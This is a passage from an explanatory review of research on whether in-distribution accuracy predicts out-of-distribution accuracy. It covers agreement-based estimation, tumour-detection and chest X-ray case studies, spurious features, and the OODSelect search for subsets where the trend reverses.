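| OOD test set | Accuracy line | Agreement line | R² of accuracy, agreement | Average error of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842x − 0.216 | 0.857x − 0.205 | 0.999, 0.997 | 1.1 points |
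| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768x − 0.287 | 0.839x − 0.226 | 0.999, 0.996 | 3.9 points |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946x − 0.309 | 0.972x − 0.274 | 0.997, 0.993 | 2.1 points |
| FMoW | 0.952x − 0.163 | 0.954x − 0.121 | 0.998, 0.995 | 1.3 points |
| iWildCam | 0.700x − 0.037 | 0.411x − 0.094 | 0.738, 0.424 | 5.0 points |

To estimate a model's OOD accuracy, a user fits the agreement line and applies it to the model's ID accuracy. For example, a CIFAR-10 model with 95% ID accuracy has a probit of 1.645. For CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line gives a probit of 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.20, or an accuracy of 88.6%. The accuracy line, which the user can't see, gives 87.9%. For CIFAR-10.2, the agreement line gives 87.6% and the accuracy line gives 83.6%. This error is much larger because the agreement line is too steep. The errors in the table come from a refined version of the method, which also uses how often the model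 agrees with each of the others and needs at least three models.

The accuracy lines for CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 also pass close to the point where ID and OOD accuracy both equal that of random guessing. Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy on any test set, and at an ID accuracy of 10%, the lines give OOD accuracies of 9.8% and 10.2%, respectively. The line in the Gaussian model likewise passes through 50%, the accuracy of guessing between two labels. Passing near 10% rather than through 50% may be why the real lines have an intercept that the Gaussian one lacks.

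The method compares well with alternatives such as average thresholded confidence (ATC). ATC chooses a confidence threshold on ID data so that the share of inputs above it equals the model's accuracy, then uses the share of OOD inputs above the threshold as its estimate of OOD accuracy. ATC was better than the agreement method on ImageNetV2, with an average error of 1.1 points, but far worse on iWildCam, with 12.1. It also tended to misjudge models with low OOD accuracy. Another advantage of the agreement method is that users can check whether the agreements form a line before they trust the estimate.

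### Where agreement misleads

The matching slopes appear only for neural networks, and nobody has fully explained why. On CIFAR-10 images with added fog, random forests, nearest neighbours and other classical methods had accuracies on the same line as the networks, but their agreements followed different lines.

The networks also have to differ enough in their mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) examined models trained only a little further from the same pretrained network. If they differ only in the order or subset of their training data, they tend to make the same errors on OOD inputs. Their agreement stays high while their accuracy falls, so the agreement line is too close to the diagonal and the estimates are too optimistic. Starting each model with a different random final layer reliably fixed this. On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures,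 it reduced the average error of the estimates from 37% of the true accuracy, with different data orders, to a still large 15%.

If the labels change while the inputs stay the same, the models agree exactly as often as before, so no amount of diversity helps. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line under every kind of shift. The warning sign that Baek and colleagues rely on is an empirical regularity, so a straight agreement line doesn't guarantee a straight accuracy line.

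### A wider test, and a case against R²

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods for predicting OOD performance, using 1,444 trained models and 29 test sets. For each test set, they computed Spearman's rank correlation between the predictions and the true accuracies, and counted a method as effective if the correlation was above 0.7.

| Test set | Agreement | ATC | Effective methods, of 10 |
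|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.991 | 0.951 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 5 |
| FMoW | 0.859 | 0.964 | 4 |
| iWildCam | 0.508 | 0.669 | 0 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.162 | 0.392 | 0 |

Most methods worked on synthetic corruptions, which earlier studies had used most often, but many failed on natural shifts. They did worst when the data contained a spurious feature. In CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, models learn to recognise blond hair, but most blond people in the training data are women. The models therefore tend to classify blond men as not blond with high confidence, and a method that relies on confidence counts these errors as correct predictions. To test this explanation, Yu and colleagues made predictions separately for each kind of object in PACS, a set of photographs and drawings. These subsets had no strong spurious feature, and the five methods they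 tried worked reasonably well, with average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

Yu and colleagues chose rank correlation because R² can mislead in three ways, all of which they found in their data. In one plot, a few very inaccurate models raised R² to 0.91, although the rank correlation was only 0.48. In another, R² was 0.88, but the predictions ranked the models almost backwards, with a rank correlation of −0.91. In a third, the predictions ranked the models fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.79, but R² was only 0.48 because the relationship was curved.

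Miller and colleagues' plots also include very weak models, so their high R² doesn't show that ID accuracy can be used to pick the best of five strong ones. But rank correlation ignores the size of errors. A method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 30 points would still have a perfect rank correlation. This makes it a good measure for choosing among models, but not a good one for deciding whether the chosen model is accurate enough to use.

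One response to the failures on natural shifts is to use evidence from outside the model. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine the tested model's predictions with CLIP's, weighting the more confident one more heavily, and measure how closely the model's predictions match the combination. Their average error over 18 test sets was 6.53 points, compared with 6.72 for the next-best method. With SigLIP as the outside model, it was 7.32. So far the outside evidence has helped little, and an average error of more than six points is too large for many uses.

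### Prediction from the shape of the features

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) predicts OOD performance without any OOD data, labelled or not. Just before classifying an image, a neural network represents it as a list of numbers, called features. The features of all the images in one class form a cloud of points. Chou and colleagues measure how many directions this cloud extends in, counting mainly those that matter for telling classes apart, and whether the network has compressed the cloud more than necessary.

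They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with various architectures and settings, with ID accuracies between 88% and 95%. They then froze the features and trained a new final layer to recognise the classes of other datasets, such as CIFAR-100. Networks whose clouds had more dimensions and were less excessively compressed did better on the new classes, while ID accuracy was a weak and inconsistent predictor. A plausible reason is that a network that keeps only what separates its ten training classes loses details needed to recognise other classes.

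This doesn't contradict the accuracy-on-the-line results, because the task is different. Miller and colleagues kept the classes and changed the images, whereas Chou and colleagues changed the classes and trained a new final layer for them. When Chou and colleagues tested the original networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with the classes unchanged, ID accuracy was the best predictor, although it didn't always work.

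They also applied the measures to 20 ImageNet architectures for which the software library PyTorch offers an older and a newer set of trained weights. The newer weights always have higher ImageNet accuracy. For 14 architectures, one set scored clearly better on the measures, and across nine new datasets that set performed better in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have been right in only about a third of them. But the older weights scored better on the measures for 13 of the 14 architectures, and always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 comparisons, or 67%. Most of the success may therefore reflect one difference between PyTorch's old and new training methods, and a more varied set of models would be needed to show how much the geometry adds.

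## Tumour detection across hospitals: no correlation, then an inverse one

Miller and colleagues found no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy on the tumour data, although ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy almost exactly on many other shifts. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at a new one. Two years later, another group looked more closely at models trained on the same data and found that higher ID accuracy often came with lower OOD accuracy.

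### The slides behind the patches

The dataset, Camelyon17-WILDS, consists of square patches from scanned lymph-node slides. Each patch is 96 pixels wide, and its label is "tumour" if pathologists marked any pixel in the central 32 × 32 square as tumour.

| Set | Patches | Slides | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 302,436 | 30 | 3 |
| ID test | 33,560 | The same 30 | The same 3 |
| OOD test | 85,054 | 10 others | 1 other |

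The patches come from only a few slides. Patches from one slide show the same lymph node, and patches from one hospital went through the same staining and scanning. A model that happens to handle the new hospital's stain can therefore do well on most of the 85,054 OOD patches. The ID test is also easier than it sounds, because its patches come from the same slides as the training patches.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares patches from two of the hospitals and shows that they clearly differ in colour. It also describes how colour could become a spurious feature in practice. If one hospital mainly does preventive examinations, most of its slides show healthy tissue, and a model can learn that hospital's colour as a sign of health. Testing on data from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because colour and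 health would be linked in the same way there.

### Looking for the cause of the scatter

Miller and colleagues tried several changes to see which would bring the models closer to a line.

| Models | R² |
|---|---|
| Original models | 0.40 |
| Average of ten seeds | 0.39 |
| Average of ten seeds, each stopped at its best ID validation score | 0.77 |
| Average of ten seeds, each stopped at its best score on separate OOD data | 0.46 |
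| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet, average of ten seeds | 0.14 |
| Trained with altered colours | 0.77 |
| Trained with altered colours, average of ten seeds | 0.95 |

Averaging over seeds did not reduce the scatter among the original models, which suggests that it was not mostly due to luck in training. Altering the colours of the training images to imitate the visual differences between hospitals reduced the scatter much more, and also raised the average OOD accuracy. This is good evidence that staining causes much of the scatter. But all the models trained this way had fairly high ID accuracy, so weaker models might not follow the same line.

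Another possible cause is that the test patches resemble each other too much. Miller and colleagues simulated this with pictures of aeroplanes and cats from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. They made test sets of 10,000 images by altering a few pictures per class many times each. With one or two originals per class, the models' results were far from a line. As the number of originals grew into the hundreds, R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94. Repetitive training data weakened the correlation much less, with an R² of 0.89 for two originals per class. Some of the scatter on the tumour data may therefore come from testing on ten slides, and a test on hundreds of slides might show a clearer trend.

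The overlap between training and ID test slides may also affect the correlation. In an early version of the iWildCam data, photographs from the same burst could be in both the training set and the ID test set. The correlation was much weaker on that version, and the fine-tuned models had similarly high ID scores but very different OOD scores.

### Underspecification and the four patterns

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this kind of problem "underspecification", meaning that the training data don't determine how a model will behave elsewhere. Suppose a model can reach 95% at the old hospitals by using either cell shape or stain shade. ERM doesn't favour either, so which one the model uses may depend on the architecture or the random seed. More patches from the same hospitals wouldn't help, since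 both features would still work on them. Someone has to add information, for example by altering the colours of the training images.

To find out how common such cases are, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) used 36 image datasets to form 172 pairs of an ID and an OOD dataset with the same classes (*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*). They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks from nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet and found four typical patterns.

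| Pattern | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Clip art to sketches | Better ID models are better OOD |
| Vertical line | Sketches to photographs | Models with similar ID scores differ OOD |
| Low horizontal line | Infographics to quick drawings | All models fail OOD |
| No clear trend | One camera-trap location to another | The ID score says little about the OOD score |

The networks' OOD ranking was largely random from one dataset to the next. If the vertical line only meant that the ID test was too easy to separate good networks from bad ones, the same networks should have been best OOD on every dataset.

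Wenzel and colleagues never found an inverse correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. Averaged over the tasks, ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy better than any other measure they computed on ID data, including calibration and accuracy on corrupted images. They therefore advised improving ID accuracy as the main way to raise OOD accuracy. Accuracy on another OOD dataset was an even better predictor, so it is the better choice when such data is available.

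This is sensible advice for an unknown dataset, but it depends on which models Wenzel and colleagues trained. For each architecture they used four combinations of learning rate and training length, chosen to include the best-performing models. Their plots may have shown no falling line because they had few models with mediocre ID accuracy.

### How a falling line can arise

A falling line is easy to construct. Suppose a classifier can recognise an animal by its shape or by the background. The shape is the core feature and gives the right answer 80% of the time everywhere. The background gives the right answer 95% of the time ID but only 30% of the time OOD. If a model uses the background with probability p and the shape otherwise, then

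ID accuracy = 0.80(1 − p) + 0.95p = 0.80 + 0.15p

OOD accuracy = 0.80(1 − p) + 0.30p = 0.80 − 0.50p

| p | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 95% | 30% |

OOD accuracy falls by 3.3 points for each extra point of ID accuracy. ERM pushes p towards 1, and more training data from the same source won't change that. If the two features' errors are independent, even the best combination of them follows the background whenever they disagree.

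Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, call this misspecification of training, because the objective rewards a feature that harms OOD performance. Underspecification is a different problem, which would arise if the background gave the right label only 80% of the time ID. Every value of p would then give an ID accuracy of 80%, while OOD accuracy could be anything from 30% to 80%, so the models would form a vertical line on a plot of OOD against ID accuracy.

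The line can fall even if the background is still a useful clue OOD. If the background were right 70% of the time there, for example, a model would lose accuracy by using it instead of the shape. The line rises only if the background is more reliable than the shape in both distributions.

Real models also differ in how well they recognise the shape, and recognising it better raises accuracy on both test sets. Across a collection of models, the two accuracies can therefore rise together where the models differ mainly in how well they recognise the shape, and move in opposite directions where they differ mainly in how much they use the background.

 

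*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) explains that in linear regression, learning a spurious feature can lower the ID test loss while raising a lower bound on the OOD loss.

A text classifier in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) behaved much like the toy model. In its training data, a cue involving actors was correlated with the label. The study compared ERM with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which discourages a model from using features whose relation to the label varies between parts of the training data.

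| Test data | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Cue agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| No cue | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Cue contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

ERM was 14.4 points better when the cue agreed with the label and 9.7 points worse when it didn't. ERM's average over the three conditions was still higher, at 73.4% compared with 70.4%, so the average alone would not have shown how much ERM relied on the cue.

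### Retraining the last layer

Teney and colleagues looked for an inverse correlation in the tumour data. They took ten DenseNet-121 networks that the dataset's makers had trained with different seeds, and retrained only the last layer of each from scratch. This layer is a linear classifier that turns the network's features into a prediction. With ten seeds and ten training lengths, from 1 to 10 epochs (passes through the training data), they obtained 100 classifiers per network and 1,000 in total.

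These classifiers had very similar ID accuracies, so Teney and colleagues also used a method that produces more varied ones. It trains 24 classifiers at once on the same features and penalises them for being alike:

L = L_classification + λ Σₓ Σ_{i<j} ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h)

Here h is the features of a training image x, and the gradient ∇gᵢ(h) describes how classifier i's top output score responds to small changes in those features. The dot product is large if two classifiers respond to the same features in the same way, and zero if they respond to unrelated ones. Teney and colleagues set λ to 10 because this gave a wide range of ID accuracies. They repeated all 1,000 runs with this method, which gave them 24,000 more classifiers.

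Within nearly every network, the ordinary classifiers with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy, mostly because of differences in training length. The effect was small, with the close-up plots covering only about two percentage points on each axis. The pattern was much clearer among the varied classifiers. In several networks, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, and some varied classifiers had lower ID accuracy but higher OOD accuracy than the ordinary ones. Mixing in random guesses can't explain this, because guessing also lowers OOD accuracy when that accuracy is above 50%.

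### How pooling hides the trend

When Teney and colleagues put all ten networks on one plot, using only the ordinary classifiers trained for 10 epochs, they got a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had found. An invented example with two networks shows why.

| | 1 epoch | 5 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network X, ID accuracy | 96.5% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Network X, OOD accuracy | 82% | 81% | 80% |
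| Network Y, ID accuracy | 96.5% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Network Y, OOD accuracy | 88% | 87% | 86% |

The correlation is −1 within each network but only −0.26 over all six points, because the difference between the networks is much larger than the effect of training length. At 10 epochs, the two networks have the same ID accuracy but differ by six percentage points OOD, so their points lie on a vertical line.

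The pooled plot is the one needed for choosing between finished networks, and it shows that ID accuracy does not help with that choice, while deciding how long to train one network requires the separate plots. For the ordinary classifiers, the choice of network mattered far more than the number of epochs.

### Five more datasets

Teney and colleagues then tested five other datasets without the diversity method, using ERM and several well-known alternatives. They repeated each experiment with ten seeds and plotted the accuracies after every epoch. They report inverse patterns, to different extents, on four of the five datasets. The supplement to *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* has the details.

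| Dataset | Task | Relation between ID and OOD performance |
|---|---|---|
| WildTime-arXiv | Find a paper's category from its abstract | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | Sort birds into two classes | Clear trade-off |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Trade-off when fine-tuning the whole model, very little when training only the last layer |
| WildTime-Yearbook | Classify portraits as male or female | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the best models |
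| WildTime-MIMIC-Readmission | Predict whether a patient will soon return to hospital | Mostly positive |

"Four of five" therefore includes one dataset on which the two accuracies mostly rise together.

WildTime-arXiv involves classifying papers into 172 categories, with ID and OOD papers from different periods. Teney and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-tiny, a small language model, on it. ID accuracies were mostly between 44% and 54%, and OOD accuracies between 39% and 49%. The epoch with the best ID accuracy usually wasn't the one with the best OOD accuracy, and methods that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. This may be partly because some subjects became more popular. A model that learns which categories are common in the training period gains accuracy on papers from that period but may lose accuracy on papers from other periods.

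In the Waterbirds training data, each class of bird usually appears on one type of background, and the test data reverse the pairing. The OOD score is the accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Teney and colleagues found the inverse pattern both when they fine-tuned a whole ResNet-50 and when they trained only a linear classifier on its features. The full fine-tuning result matters because only the last layer was retrained in the tumour experiment.

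But Waterbirds is a synthetic dataset designed around a spurious feature, so a reversal there is weak evidence of how often reversals occur in practice. Results on Waterbirds also don't always carry over to similar benchmarks. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that methods with higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds tended to have lower worst-group accuracy on NICO++, another benchmark for spurious features.

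### Choosing a model by its ID score

Developers of OOD generalisation methods have to choose settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing them. It compared nine algorithms on seven datasets under three selection rules, and found that carefully implemented ERM performed as well as the best methods.

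A common rule is to keep the model with the highest ID validation score. In the toy case, this rule keeps the model with 95% ID and 30% OOD accuracy and discards the one with 80% on both. Researchers usually measure OOD accuracy only for the models they keep, so they wouldn't find out that the discarded model had higher OOD accuracy.

Teney and colleagues give a real example, the Spawrious benchmark built by Lynch and colleagues. Lynch and colleagues tuned their models for ID performance and reported no correlation between ID and OOD performance, with all methods at 98–99% ID. The tuning had removed nearly all the variation in ID performance, so they could hardly have found a correlation, positive or negative.

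The objection is right about what such experiments can show, but it doesn't provide a better rule for selecting models. A developer with no OOD data can't tell which of the models with lower ID scores are better OOD, and most of them will be worse. Teney and colleagues recommend tracking several measures, such as performance on multiple distributions. This fits Wenzel and colleagues' finding that accuracy on another OOD dataset is the best predictor.

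### Wrong labels and irrelevant features

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to get an inverse correlation. It requires wrong labels in the training data and many nuisance features (features irrelevant to the task).

A model can't use the relevant features to fit a wrong label, because those features predict the correct one. To fit every training label, it has to memorise the wrong ones using nuisance features. This may do little harm in-distribution, but if the nuisance features shift, the model's predictions shift with them.

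Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting error for a linear classifier with weights w, which predicts the positive class when wᵀx is above zero. The shift adds a random amount δᵢ, with mean νᵢ, to each nuisance feature and leaves the relevant features unchanged. Let m be the number of nuisance features that the classifier uses. The bound has three conditions:

- The weights on these m features all have sizes between τ and M.
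- On average, the shift pushes against the weights, so that −Σ wᵢνᵢ ≥ γ Σ |wᵢ| for some γ above zero.
- No input in the positive class has a score wᵀx above τγm.

If the δᵢ are also independent and vary no more wildly than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the shift flips the prediction for any input in the positive class with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²))

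where C is the highest score of any such input. For example, let τ, M and σ be 1, γ be 0.25 and C be 5. The probability is at least 27% with 40 nuisance features, 86% with 100 and 99% with 200. Each feature pushes the score only slightly in the wrong direction, but the pushes add up in proportion to m, while the random variation grows only with its square root.

In a simulation with one relevant feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels, larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy. The larger sets contained more wrong labels, so the classifier used more nuisance features. When the labels were correct, larger training sets raised both accuracies.

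The condition on the direction of the shift is the weak point. In the simulation, Sanyal and colleagues chose the shift after training so that it pushed against each model's weights, as the adversary does in the Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues. A random direction among 299 features would usually be within a few degrees of perpendicular to the weights. Sanyal and colleagues argue that even a slight misalignment is enough, but in their simulation the correlation was inverse only when the shift was within about 45 degrees of the direction opposite to the weights, and it became positive as that angle approached 90 degrees.

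Their experiments on images, which didn't need an adversary, used satellite photographs from FMoW showing five kinds of land use. The researchers paired regions with labels in 90% of the training data, added label noise with 50% probability, and fine-tuned about 400 networks.

| Region paired with label | Label noise | Fits all training labels | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Inverse |
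| Yes | No | Yes | Positive |
| Yes | Yes | No | Positive, but weaker |
| No | Yes | Not specified | Almost zero |

The networks that didn't fit all the training labels had stopped training early, had stronger regularisation or were narrower. So the reversal in this experiment needed the spurious feature, the noise and the memorisation together. In the toy case, a spurious feature alone is enough because the models differ only in how much they use it.

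Noise of 50% is extreme. When Sanyal and colleagues also trained networks on coloured handwritten digits with varying amounts of noise, the correlation stayed positive at low noise and became negative only at higher levels. Ordinary labelling errors may therefore weaken the relation between ID and OOD accuracy without reversing it.

### How common reversals are, and how to avoid them

Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how often inverse correlations occur. Their experiments prove that such correlations exist, which refutes the idea that ID accuracy is always a safe guide. But Wenzel and colleagues saw none in 172 dataset pairs, so inverse correlations are probably uncommon among models tuned in the usual way. Nobody knows how common they would be in a broader collection of models. The diversity method takes too much computation to apply easily to whole networks, so the tumour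 experiment used it only on the last layer.

More recent studies found related trade-offs in other settings. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that process images and text, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on varying proportions of examples with misleading features. As the proportion rose, both models got better at examples with new kinds of misleading features and worse at ordinary ones. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found subsets of OOD data on which the usual positive trend does not hold.

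*CIV-DG* (2026) reports results for three existing methods on a resampled version of the tumour data. The methods' ranking by average accuracy is the reverse of their ranking by worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 92.45% | 67.82% |
| LISA | 92.18% | 68.94% |
| DFR | 91.92% | 69.85% |

This is weak evidence of a trade-off. The differences in average accuracy are about as large as the reported errors, and three methods would rank in exactly opposite orders one time in six by chance.

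*SpurBreast* (2025) shows that ID scores can be badly misleading in medical imaging. It trained networks on breast MRI scans in which the label correlated with the scanner's magnetic field strength or the image's vertical alignment. Validation accuracy reached almost 100% within a few epochs, while test accuracy stayed at about 50%. When the label correlated with ethnicity, menopause status or type of surgery instead, test accuracy stayed above 70%. A spurious feature reduces test accuracy more when networks can learn it easily.

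A trade-off among one set of models also doesn't limit what other models can achieve. By 2023, the best methods on the tumour data already had higher ID and OOD accuracy than any classifier Teney and colleagues had trained, because they added knowledge about the task. One of them, described in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), learns how images change from one hospital to another, then trains a classifier to give the same answer before and after such a change. This raised accuracy by more than 20 percentage points over the baselines. The method in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) also models the differences between hospitals. It had the highest accuracy at held-out hospitals among the methods the paper compared, all of which used the same small network.

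## Chest X-rays and camera traps: reversals hidden in the average

A model with a higher ID score can have a higher average OOD score and still do worse on many OOD cases. Suppose the OOD cases fall into two groups, and developers replace a model that has 80% ID accuracy with one that has 90%.

| Group | Share of OOD cases | Accuracy of old model | Accuracy of new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 70% | 60% | 80% |
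| Smaller | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| All cases | 100% | 57% | 68% |

Average accuracy rises by 11 points, although the new model makes more mistakes in the smaller group. A plot of average accuracies would show an ordinary rising line. Scoring each group separately would reveal the decline, but at a new hospital the groups may be unknown. Salaudeen and colleagues developed OODSelect to search for such groups using only a record of which cases each model got right.

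### How OODSelect searches

Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models on each dataset's ID data, varying the architecture, pretraining and settings. They measured each model's ID accuracy and ran the model on every OOD example. They recorded the OOD results in a matrix Z with one row per model and one column per example, where Zᵢⱼ is 1 if model i is right about example j and 0 otherwise.

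A selection vector s has a 1 for each example to keep and a 0 for the rest. The accuracy of model i on the selected examples is

OODᵢ(s) = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼsⱼ / Σⱼ sⱼ

OODSelect searches for the selection s that minimizes the Pearson correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, both on the probit scale. The number of selected examples is fixed at a chosen size S, because otherwise the search could return only a handful of odd images. An invented case with three models and six images shows how this works.

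| ID accuracy | Images 1 to 6 | All six right | Images 1 and 2 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 2 |
| 80% | 0 1 1 0 0 1 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 2 |
| 90% | 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 |

Nobody could try every selection on real data, since there are more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose 1,000 images out of 6,122. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore let each entry of s take any value between 0 and 1 and use gradient descent to minimise

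corr(ID, OOD(s)) + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²

The second term penalises selections of the wrong size. Gradient descent may miss the best selection, so reversals stronger than the ones it finds could exist.

They also divide the models into three sets. The search uses 60% of the models to select examples and another 20% to choose between versions of the selection. The reported correlations come from the remaining 20%, which had no influence on the choice of examples.

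### What the search found

The chest X-ray models predicted whether an image showed any abnormal finding. They trained on four collections of X-rays, and the OOD images came from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR, which was collected at a single institution. In Terra Incognita, models learn to identify ten kinds of animal in photographs from three camera-trap locations and are then tested on photographs from a fourth.

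For the X-rays, the main plot shows a correlation of 0.86 across all 71,433 OOD images and −0.60 across a selected subset of 55,000. For Terra Incognita, the correlation is 0.89 across all images and −0.77 across a subset of 1,000. The table uses the detailed results, which for the X-rays differ slightly from the plot. For every dataset except Terra Incognita, the table shows the largest subset with a reversal, which Salaudeen and colleagues count as a Pearson correlation of −0.3 or lower.

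| OOD data | All cases | Pearson, all | Selected cases | Pearson, selected | Spearman, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,000 | −0.77 | −0.22 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
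| VLCS, photographs of objects | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The X-ray result is uncertain at 55,000 images, where the standard error is 0.14, but very clear for smaller subsets, with a correlation of −0.99 at 30,000 images. The search found almost nothing on PACS.

Salaudeen and colleagues found high correlations for all the tumour patches, whereas Miller and colleagues found no correlation on Camelyon17. These results don't contradict each other, because Salaudeen and colleagues held out two hospitals that aren't part of the usual OOD test set.

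Salaudeen and colleagues say their conclusions hold under Spearman's rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few extreme models. They do for the X-rays and CivilComments, but not for PACS or hospital 5, where the rank correlation on the selected cases is positive. At hospital 5, the largest subset with a clearly negative rank correlation has 15,000 patches, a quarter of the number in the table.

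The size of a subset also overstates how many cases the better models handle worse. In the opening example, a subset made up of the whole smaller group and a seventh of the larger one contains 40% of all cases. Accuracy on this subset falls from 52.5% to 50%, even though a quarter of its cases come from the group where accuracy rises. OODSelect can enlarge a subset in the same way until the gains in accuracy nearly cancel the losses.

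Jarvis, in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the new data. The 75% figure is overstated, because a correlation of about −0.5 doesn't imply that the best model on average ranks last on a subset. Even the model with the lowest average on a subset can do better than the others on many of the patients in it.

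### What the selected cases have in common

The selected camera-trap photographs include bobcats that are partly hidden and bobcats in infrared. The photographs left out look more like the training data, such as a bobcat in daylight at the centre of the picture. A model that learns to rely on daylight could gain ID accuracy and lose accuracy on the infrared images.

Salaudeen and colleagues used the medical records that come with the X-rays to compare the patients. The selected subset differed significantly from the full set in sex, race, the presence of support devices and the frequency of "Pleural Other", a category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions and on those with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity.

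The reported size of the pleural difference is hard to interpret. Salaudeen and colleagues put the share of "Pleural Other" at 61% in the full set and 68% in the subset. But only about 62% of patients in the full set had any finding, so nearly every patient with a finding would need to have this one condition.

For datasets without such records, Salaudeen and colleagues had AI models describe how the selected images differed from ID images. The descriptions for Terra Incognita were plausible and included frost, motion blur and glare. One description for VLCS was "x-ray or radiographic", though the dataset contains photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people. Salaudeen and colleagues call the results inconsistent. They also found that subsets of different sizes overlapped more than random subsets would. This suggests that the search keeps finding the same images, but it doesn't explain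 what those images share.

### Whether a search would always succeed

With tens of thousands of examples to choose from, a search could find a falling line by luck, by selecting images that a few weak models happened to get right and a few strong ones happened to get wrong. Such luck wouldn't carry over to new models, and the correlations in the table come from models that played no part in the selection. The best evidence that the reversals are real comes from the X-rays, where the reversal was weaker but still present when the models used for selection and those used for testing came from different families, such as ResNets and vision transformers.

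The other controls are less informative. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, at 0.84 for 55,000 X-rays, but a large random subset should resemble the full set. Salaudeen and colleagues also selected the images that the most models got wrong. On the X-rays, the correlation for up to 1,000 of these was zero, as it would be if every model got every image wrong. It fell to −0.44 for 7,500 images and rose to 0.84 for 55,000. Choosing the images least similar to the ID data, as measured by CLIP, also often gave positive correlations, so unfamiliar images alone don't explain the reversals.

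These controls do not explain why better models do worse on the selected images. A spurious feature is one possible cause, and wrong labels are another. In a task with two labels, a model's answer on a mislabelled image is marked correct exactly when the model misclassifies the image. If a weak model classifies 60% of such images correctly and a strong one 90%, their scores are 40% and 10%. New models would show the same pattern. Images that look like the wrong class have a similar effect, because a model that guesses gets half of them right while a competent one consistently misclassifies them.

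One result counts against wrong labels as the main cause. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested models trained on images and text but not on the ID data. Among these models, accuracy on the selected images rose with ID accuracy, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on the tumour patches. If most of the selected images had wrong labels, the better models should have scored lower here too. The argument is stronger for everyday photographs than for X-rays and tumour slides, because these general models may have learned little about medical images.

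Running the same search on ID test images would help separate the explanations. Wrong labels and deceptive images also occur in ID data, so a reversal of the same size there would mean the distribution shift did not cause it.

### Benchmarks that reward spurious features

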